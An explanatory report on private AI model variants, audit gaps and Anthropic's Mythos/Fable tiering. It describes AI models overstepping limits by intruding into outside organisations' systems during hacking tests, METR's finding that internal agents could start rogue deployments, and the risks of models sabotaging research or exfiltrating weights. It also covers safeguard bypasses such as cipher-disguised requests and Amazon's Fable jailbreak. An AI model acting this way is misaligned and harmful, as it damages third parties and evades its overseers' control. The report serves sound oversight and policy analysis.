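# Private AI model versions for insiders and favoured clients, and whether the deployed system is the one that was checked

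## What a private model version is, and what an audit covers

A private model version is a version of an AI system that its developer does not offer to the public. The developer may keep it for its own staff, sell it to a few chosen customers or lend it to outside testers. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before the public could use it, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Many private versions are harmless and some are necessary, but they raise the questions of whether the people who hold them can do things that others cannot, and whether the system that the public uses is the one that somebody checked for safety.

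### The parts of a deployed system

When a company deploys an AI model, it runs several parts together. The core is the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions, which come before the user's words and are usually hidden from the user. Safeguard classifiers are separate models that screen requests or answers and block or reroute dangerous ones. Tools let the model search the web or run code. Usage limits set how many requests a customer may send and how much computing goes into each answer. Some products also have a router, which picks one of several models to handle a request. A model variant is a version that differs from another in any of these parts.

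Abraham and Bucknall, in *Silent Updates* (2026), sort the possible changes by depth. The deepest alter the weights through further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision). Changes to the prompt, the classifiers, the tools, the router or the computing budget do not alter the weights. Others appear only at the surface, as when a company's chatbot and its API (which other firms' software uses to call the model) run different versions under one name.

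Two variants can therefore have the same weights and behave differently. Microsoft's cloud service applies a default content filter to the OpenAI models it hosts, and OpenAI's own API lacks that filter, so the same request can be refused on one service and answered on the other. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "two configurations" of one model with different safeguards.

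### One model, four variants

Suppose that a company has trained a model and named it Heron. It may soon be running four variants, something like these. (A snapshot is a fixed copy of the weights, saved at one moment.)

| | Public | Staff | Client (a power company) | Testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The released snapshot | The same, plus a newer model still in training | The released snapshot, trained further on the client's manuals | A snapshot from some weeks before release |
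| System prompt | The company's | Whatever the employee writes | Written for the client | None |
| Safeguard classifiers | All on | Mostly off | Cybersecurity filter off | On for some tests, off for others |
| Tools | Web search | Company code and computing cluster | The client's own network | A sealed-off test computer |
| Usage limits | Daily cap | None | Set by contract | Raised while testing lasts |

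The public variant is the easiest to study because anyone with an account can question it, and the company usually publishes a system card, its own report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. But companies can still restrict outside study through their terms of service. Of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, six have terms that forbid outside benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it.

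Developers keep staff variants for practical reasons. Employees try out a model before customers get it, and they use it to write code and run experiments, which requires giving it access to private files. Safety researchers also need a helpful-only model, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests, because a version that refuses to answer would reveal little about how much Heron could help someone build a bomb. Kwon and Casper, in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), add that staff can sometimes rewrite the system prompt or connect the model to other AI systems, whereas outside customers get metered and logged access through a fixed interface.

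Writers disagree over what counts as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues, like Kwon and Casper, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues object in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that this excludes models that are also on sale, even when they do a laboratory's most sensitive work, such as AI research or making training data. Under the narrow definition, Heron would stop counting as internally deployed on the day of its release, though staff went on using it with more permissions than any customer has. For comparing variants, it is more useful to define internal deployment as the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it.

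Evidence about staff variants is thin. Some of it comes from the companies, like the six months of GPT-4, and some from the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a story from The Information, which cites one unnamed person as saying that OpenAI's security team feeds leaked news stories into a ChatGPT with access to employees' documents, email and Slack messages to trace the leaker. What makes the version special is unknown. It may be the ordinary model with unusual tools, which would still make it a variant. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, which is good evidence of what staff believe but weaker evidence of what the models can do. Stix and colleagues concede that their account of internal systems with fewer safeguards is speculative because outsiders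 can't see those systems.

They also list who might have access: the whole company, chosen teams, a few leaders or, in the most restrictive case, only the chief executive. They present this as a possibility and name no company that does it. As of December 2026, no news outlet, company or researcher appears to have confirmed a secret model version built for an executive. The closest example is an AI agent that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, is building to help him in his job. Drawing on the Wall Street Journal, Zillman (2026) reports in *What Mark Zuckerberg's AI sidekick could teach CEOs about leading by example* that the tool gets him information he would otherwise have to collect from several people, but gives few other details. The account gives no sign of separate weights or lifted safeguards, and the tool is not secret, since a national newspaper has described it.

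Companies often announce the versions they make for particular clients. In May 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson 2024) reported that Microsoft had deployed a model with no internet connection so that US intelligence agencies could use it on top-secret material. Companies also release some models to a small group first. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, and Anthropic returned Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Such announcements show that a version exists and roughly who has it, but outsiders mostly depend on the company's description to know what it has switched on or off in that version.

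Testers get their own version because a good test often requires something the public should not have. Anthropic and OpenAI gave two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, non-public versions of their safeguard classifiers. The testers found several ways to get past the classifiers, including requests disguised in cipher, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues rightly cite this as a benefit of openness. But the testers examined a different version from the one customers used, so applying their findings to the public product requires accounting for the differences.

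### When a private version becomes a problem

A variant becomes a problem when outsiders do not know it exists, when it gives its users an advantage over others, or when it escapes the checks that others rely on. Any of these can happen without the others. Microsoft announced its model for the intelligence agencies, but the model may still give them an advantage. A helpful-only model that three researchers use in a locked room gives them no power over anyone, yet tests of the public version reveal little about it. Secrecy can also directly prevent a check from working. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, points to reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June 2026 and did not face export controls, and it calls this gap the "undisclosed-models loophole".

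METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made the general case for examining models before release in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Developers' safety policies and the work of outside evaluators had centred on tests shortly before public release, like crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medicines. That approach suits products that mainly endanger the customer, but METR argued that a powerful model can harm people who never use it. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, and the model itself may sabotage research or copy its weights out of the company's computers if training has given it goals its developers did not intend. A test just before release comes too late to prevent earlier misuse or sabotage, and does little about theft. Theft is also the hardest of these risks to eliminate,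 because a company can end the risks of use by no longer using the model, but somebody can still steal the weights for as long as they exist.

METR also argued that people are easier to fool with photorealistic pictures of events that never happened if they don't know that unrestricted image generators can produce them. It therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, secure the weights, monitor what staff and models do, publish their rules for deciding such matters, and protect whistleblowers better. It granted that pre-release tests prevent many harms and that keeping a model's existence quiet gives some protection against theft.

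The point about timing is hard to dispute, since a test done after internal use cannot prevent misuse during that use. But METR did not estimate how large the danger is or cite an actual case. OpenAI has since acted as though the danger were real. Its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in 2026, reports that the company tightened security around internal development and deployment, with stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights.

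### What an audit or a system card vouches for

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" to mean an assessment by a third party with deep access to non-public information. The auditor verifies the company's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. A system card is the company's own account of its system. In both, a test result describes one variant in one setting at one time.

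A model's test scores depend on the settings used, which a headline score may not show. OpenAI (2026) treats the safety results of its GPT-5.5 model as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model with extra computing run in parallel, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the difference could matter. Unless the system card notes otherwise, the results come from offline runs, not the live product. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning setting, to capture the vast majority of use, and capability at the highest, to find the upper limit. Each choice is sensible, but neither set of scores shows how reliably the model refuses at the highest reasoning setting.

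Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, so they want auditors to state the conditions on which each finding depends and to withdraw it when those conditions no longer hold. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) compares audits of models, whole systems and company governance. Of the three, model audits give the strongest direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they lose their validity fastest.

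Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. An auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, so auditors today have to take much of what the company tells them on trust, possibly including which model they are testing.

### Three ways an audit can miss the deployed system

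Even a careful audit can fail to match what people use, through substitution, drift or a hidden variant. (A secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of a model to advance a particular person's or group's interests, is a separate danger, because it could sit inside the very variant that the auditors tested.)

Substitution means that the company serves a different variant from the one tested. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a public way to rule this out at nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Seven publish numerical safety results. Only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it tested, but some dangerous-capability figures in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 are the highest across several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that its API serves the model in its safety report. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covers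 "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers call dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and OpenAI does not specify in the card which dated version it tested. An API may return a model name with each answer, but the company supplies that name, so it is not independent evidence of which model was used.

Abraham and Bucknall worked from public material with a single rater, and they stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. They found that proof is missing, but they did not catch any company swapping models. Some means of proof already exist. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes. The customer must still trust Replicate to run the version identified by the hash. Attestation aims to reduce the need for that trust by having the hardware provide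 signed evidence of what is running.

Drift occurs when the company changes the tested variant after the test. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so the model changed repeatedly even for customers who never changed their code. DeepSeek recorded the changes in its release notes. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" only for an undisclosed change that materially affects users, which can be just a new classifier or routing rule. Only two of the nine developers they examined flag safety-relevant changes in their public change logs. OpenAI published new safety results with the August update to GPT-5.6, so readers could at least see that the earlier results no longer applied.

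A hidden variant is an additional model version that outsiders do not know exists. In March 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a model more capable than any it had released, after a data leak revealed the model (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). A few early-access customers already had it. An auditor who had examined every public Claude model without error the week before would still have missed the strongest one. Kwon and Casper point out that outsiders can learn about released products because users report faults, researchers probe them, and journalists and competitors examine them. A model that runs only inside a company gets no such scrutiny, and querying the public system will not reveal it. Outsiders learn of it when the company tells them, somebody leaks it, or a law requires the company to report it.

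## One model, two versions: Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic released two configurations of one model in June 2026. The public could buy access to Claude Fable 5, but only a small group of approved organisations could use the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic announced both versions and described them in a long system card, so outsiders know far more about this restricted version than about most. Even so, critics have disputed when the company should have assessed the underlying technology in public, and whether a company should decide who gets the stronger version.

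### From internal use to Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview preceded both versions. Early signs in training suggested that it would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's computer systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company therefore held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) for the first time before letting staff use a model widely. The model passed, and staff got an early version on 24 February 2026.

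They used it heavily for coding, for generating data and as an autonomous agent. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) judged the risk of the model causing serious harm of its own accord "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also reported errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think these errors were dangerous at this level of ability, but conceded that the same standard of work would be inadequate for stronger models.

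In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the decision to give staff access to the model was potentially the most important of all because, as METR had argued, a misaligned model can do harm before its release. He expected Anthropic's many tests to catch most severe problems, but thought a misaligned model could pass all of them if it had learned certain fairly simple strategies during training and nobody had noticed.

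Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, after the data leak in March had revealed it. In tests, Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, without human help. That ability can help defenders repair software or attackers break into it. Anthropic decided against a general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that allow them to use it only for cybersecurity work.

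No rule forced Anthropic to hold the model back. The company said its decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Under that policy, it had judged that catastrophic risks remained low. Mowshowitz found it alarming that applying the policy had not revealed the danger from hacking, especially since Anthropic already knew about Mythos when it issued the version then in force. He was reassured that the company held the model back anyway, but noted that the public is left relying on trust.

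### The dispute over the February risk report

Staff got Mythos Preview on the same day that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. The new version committed the company to publishing regular risk reports, which it expected to do every three to six months, and the first came out with the policy. Online commenters who noticed the shared date asked whether that February report should have covered Mythos Preview.

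Which models a risk report covers depends on which of Anthropic's descriptions one reads. Under section 3.1 of the policy, a report covers every publicly deployed model, but it covers internally deployed models only "when we determine" that they could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Anthropic has described the scope more broadly elsewhere. It wrote in the policy's public change log that the reports quantify risk "across all our deployed models", and in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that they cover "all of our models at the time of publication".

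The February report did not cover Mythos Preview. METR, which reviewed part of it, noted in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report makes claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic later described Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than Opus 4.6.

Under section 3.1, Anthropic had to include the model only if staff were already using it when the report came out and the company had determined that it could pose significantly greater risks. It is unclear whether staff got the model before or after the report came out that day. The special 24-hour review shows that Anthropic was already worried about the risks, though it may not yet have known how good the model was at hacking. One commenter observed that a company trying to keep the model out of the report could have waited until 25 February to give it to staff. That is a fair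 point against the suspicion that Anthropic deliberately avoided the requirement, but it does not settle whether the report should have mentioned the model.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered the question in public. The policy leaves the determination to the company, so the omission probably did not breach the text. But it left the most capable model in use at Anthropic without a public risk assessment for six weeks, until the risk update of 7 April, while a reader of the change log would have assumed that the model had one.

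The next full report, in August, did cover models that the public could not use. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report discusses two internal models, one broadly similar to Mythos 5 and one somewhat more capable. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic has no plans to release the stronger one.

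### How Fable hands over a request

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it said it hoped to offer abilities like Mythos's to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together. Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts by competitors to distil the model.

If a programmer asks Fable to reorganise a billing system, the classifiers don't flag the request and Fable answers. If the programmer then asks for code that exploits a flaw in a web server, a classifier stops Fable from responding, and Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead. In Anthropic's own apps, a notice shows the user which model replied. API customers get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up the switch to another model.

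Anthropic reported that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the remaining sessions Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. The rate probably varies widely among users. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could encounter the fallback far more often than a novelist.

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. With this margin, a user who finds a small gap in the classifiers will usually reach something harmless that the company blocked out of caution, rather than anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model and accepted that this would frustrate some legitimate users.

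In Anthropic's tests, Fable made no progress on offensive hacking tasks with the classifiers on, but nobody in those tests tried to get round them. A programme that paid outsiders to find weaknesses produced no universal jailbreak (a method that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone uses them widely.

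The two names cover more than two variants. The launch announcement describes a Mythos 5 for security partners with the cyber safeguards lifted, and a version for selected biologists that keeps those safeguards but has the biology and chemistry ones lifted. In one place Anthropic calls the biologists' version Fable 5 with safeguards removed, and in another it lists that version under Mythos 5. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the name alone which safeguards are off.

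The system card deals with this fairly well. For each evaluation, Anthropic indicates whether it tested Mythos 5, to measure the underlying abilities, or Fable 5, to match what the public gets. Some of the biological weapons tests used a third variant, an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic expected the snapshot's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to the final model's but did not compare the two directly.

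### A safeguard that users could not see

TechSpot reported that Fable "silently" sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's launch announcement and system card both promise users a notice, and TechSpot gave no evidence that the switch is silent. There is no good reason to think that Anthropic hid the switch for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation.

Anthropic did plan to hide another safeguard from users. The first edition of the system card said it would apply to requests to help build frontier language models, for example by designing AI chips or the software for large training runs. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, drew attention to the passage the day after the launch. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and Fable would not hand the request to another model. Anthropic would instead make Fable less effective by altering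 the prompt, steering the model's internal activity as it worked, or applying a small amount of extra training. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The affected customers would have been using a weaker variant under the name Fable 5. Anyone who read the system card closely could learn that such interventions existed, but an engineer who got a poor answer about chip design could not tell whether an intervention had caused it. Willison disliked the idea of a model that quietly corrupts its answers to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals.

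Others called it "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised on 11 June, according to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026). The company said that from that week it would visibly send such requests to Opus 4.8, as it did with those about hacking or biology, and it amended the system card. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time, whereas a company can aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner.

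Anthropic said it restricted such requests for safety, because it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker protections. But it also has an obvious commercial interest in not helping its rivals, and a heading in its system card refers to "competitive use safeguards". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the secrecy as a serious mistake but accepts the restriction, on the ground that either motive is legitimate. It seems right that a company may refuse to help its competitors, but customers who pay for Fable should know when they are getting something else.

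### Withdrawal and return

The US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after Fable 5 went on sale. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. The government's letter did not detail its security concern.

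Anthropic gave a fuller account at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic gave less capable models the same tasks. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration.

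If those results are right, the bypass gave nobody an ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, but others could repeat the comparison with models already on sale. The Amazon researchers had also shown that Fable would do something its classifiers were supposed to block, and Anthropic did not deny this.

The restricted version, Mythos 5, came back first, when the government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the public could use it again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The Fable that returned therefore differed from the one on sale in June, although Anthropic announced the change and said that the US Center for AI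 Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the government's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Axios called the resulting regulatory environment ad hoc.

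### Who may use Mythos

At first Anthropic chose the users itself. It described the partners in Glasswing, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as defenders of critical software, but an organisation could not tell from this description whether it would qualify. Counts of the partners differ. TechSpot reported about 150, while *Claude Mythos API Access Guide 2026*, a personal guide by baeseokjae, attributes to Anthropic a figure of roughly 50 at the start and about 150 more later, in over 15 countries.

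The US government soon had a say in access as well. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it planned to widen access "in consultation with the US government". After the June order, it needed official approval even to restore access for existing partners, and foreign partners had to wait longer than American ones.

A more open route grew out of the Cyber Verification Program, which began in April for Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes it as a free programme for security professionals whose legitimate defensive work keeps setting off the safeguards. Applicants had to let Anthropic retain their data. In the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), a researcher describes being blocked by the safeguards in the morning and approved by Anthropic the same afternoon. This single case suggests that vetting for the lower levels of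 access could be quick.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on 21 August, announced the addition of Mythos 5 to the company's Claude Security product and a planned expansion of the verification programme. SecurityWeek reported that Mythos-class access would come after broader permissions for Opus and Sonnet. On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which follow the same pattern, according to their *System Card* (2026). By 6 October the programme had three tiers of access and included Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Customers on any paid plan could apply.

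The current versions date from 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through a verification programme for each field. Fable 5.2 now sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

The comparison table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, shows how the split affects published results. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research by AI agents. For the two cybersecurity tests and a protein design test, the table gives scores for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2. Anthropic labels these scores clearly, but a customer cannot learn from the table how Fable does on those tasks.

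People have also used Claude without its usual safeguards outside formal programmes. The Next Web, citing the August risk report, reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access without these filters, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of this happened before Mythos existed, and the filters were narrower than Fable's. Still, there were hundreds of times more people in this group than organisations in Glasswing, so a list of approved partners can badly understate how many people have used a less restricted version.

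### Government versions and OpenAI's programme

Anthropic also makes Claude Gov, a set of models available only to US national security agencies that work in classified settings. When it announced the models in June 2025, it said that they refuse less often when handling classified material. Like the offline model that Microsoft built for the intelligence agencies, Claude Gov is publicly disclosed, but outsiders cannot examine it. Security firms can apply to use Mythos, and anyone can read its system card, but private researchers cannot get access to Claude Gov even if they are vetted.

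OpenAI's arrangement for cybersecurity is closer to Anthropic's. The newsletter AppSec Santa reported that on 30 April OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders under its existing Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It also quotes a TechCrunch headline about OpenAI's earlier criticism of Anthropic for limiting Mythos. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who had enrolled in OpenAI's programme before applying to Anthropic's, found the two similar. Because two competitors adopted similar systems within weeks, restricted access is harder to explain as one company's marketing, although both still benefit from the impression that their models are too powerful for ordinary customers.

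### The case for tiers and the case against

The argument for restricting Mythos is that defenders need time. If everyone gets access on the same day to a tool that finds unknown flaws, attackers can use the flaws before anyone has repaired them. Giving defenders access first lets them repair many of the flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Mowshowitz thought that giving Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers new ways into essentially all the software on Earth.

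The early results give this some support. TechSpot reported that Glasswing participants had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems by the June launch. The figure comes from the participants themselves and includes flaws that may not have been fixed, but it still shows that they had plenty to work on during a head start. Tiers also let the public have most of the model's other abilities sooner, since Anthropic would otherwise have had to release everything or nothing.

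The objection is that a private company decides which organisations gain an advantage. Glasswing's partners included some of the largest technology firms in the world, which can now secure their products with a tool that smaller competitors may lack. Volunteers who maintain widely used free software are worse off still, because many have no security team to use the model. Anthropic has partly answered this by opening applications and setting up a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. It has also called for regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers and give defenders more certainty about access. Until such rules exist, an organisation that Anthropic turns down must use a weaker version or go to a competitor.

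Tiers also do little against theft, since someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers. In the June system card, Anthropic acknowledged that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of accessing the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not believe such states were making this a priority.

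The head-start argument is strongest in cybersecurity, because when a large company repairs its browser, everyone who uses the browser is safer, including people Anthropic would never have given access to the model. It is weaker in biology, where the first to find a promising drug usually owns it. At the launch in June, Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had sped up parts of their work about tenfold with Mythos 5, and that nine of 14 targets had yielded strong drug candidates, which it was investigating. It also said then that most of the public's biology questions would go to Opus 4.8. The danger of helping someone design a virus may well justify that restriction, but while it lasts, Anthropic's own scientists are among the few who can do this kind of work with the full model.

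## Unreleased models at work inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models they were testing had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. The companies were measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off safeguards that their public products use. Most of what outsiders know about the models that staff work with comes from these disclosures and from two investigations by METR that year.

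### Tests with the safeguards off

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, "a highly capable, internal-only research model" was mainly responsible for the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had disabled certain safeguards so the results would reflect the models' true capabilities.

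Anthropic's three incidents involved a more varied group of models. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale; Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use; and an internal research test model. All of them ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with Anthropic's released models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic called this standard for such evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute was also testing a version of Mythos 5 without those safeguards when it took unauthorised actions online.

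For such a test, companies have to switch off classifiers that block requests, for the same reason that safety researchers need helpful-only models. But a safeguard that only watches the model and alerts a person need not affect the score. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that its production system-level guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes OpenAI's statement that safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, and adds that the monitoring OpenAI had in place did not flag what the models were doing. The internal variant therefore lacked a check that could have alerted someone, and OpenAI could probably have kept that check running in some form without spoiling the test.

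Anthropic discovered its own incidents only when it searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed either. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some it should have included. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring about the number of incidents, but Anthropic had gone about seven months without knowing that one of its models had entered someone else's computers.

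Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, said at a briefing in Washington on 29 September that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", Gioino reports. Chan suggested that switching off the cyber safeguards may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but he didn't name any. He said that, judging from those incidents, the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how the model has been used. Chan had just published a paper on AI research whose coauthors included OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders.

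Suppose Heron's developer tests it with all the classifiers on and publishes the scores. Those scores may be accurate for customers. But if employees have spent three months running Heron with the classifiers off and with access to the company's computing cluster, the scores are very little help in predicting what could go wrong during that internal use.

The incidents support Chan's point only partly, because they occurred in hacking tests. They show that variants without safeguards exist and can harm outsiders, but not how often staff use such variants for ordinary work. Outsiders can learn that only if a company tells them or allows an inspection.

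### METR's pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents the results of a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering). Each also shared non-public information about what its models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly the models were improving. METR assessed each company's internal use as a whole, and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

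The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, which included the first weeks that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, the model missing from the company's February risk report. If Anthropic gave METR its strongest model during those weeks, as the terms of the pilot suggest, an outside group was examining Mythos Preview before it was announced in April.

METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents had the means, whether they might try, and whether the companies' security and monitoring would stop them. It concluded that the agents of February and March could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to find and shut them down. It expected that to change substantially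 within months.

The terms gave METR more independence than earlier agreements, which had required it to submit certain reports to companies for approval. This time the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes for accuracy or to add information. The companies could still redact or anonymise any of their non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It reported no undisclosed redactions of that importance, but said that the companies had removed several interesting details supporting its main claims.

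A company could also leave the pilot at any time before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. People outside the process therefore can't tell whether the four companies in the report were the only ones that joined. A fifth could have withdrawn because it disliked what METR was finding, though nothing indicates that this happened.

METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stood by its conclusions and wanted clearer standards for future assessments.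 Its candour makes the report more credible, but the companies could still decide whether to allow such a report.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the second investigation, METR looked more deeply at a single company, Anthropic, and at a different question, how much AI was speeding up the development of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangements. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. The team interviewed about 15 of Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict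 reviewed this person's work.

This time METR relied on records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In its ordinary pre-release test of Mythos 5.1, METR did have access to the model, for ten business days, but it based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit METR's draft (METR, 2026).

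| | Pilot at four companies | Test of Mythos 5.1 | Assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 10 business days of model access | 12 August to 29 October 2026 |
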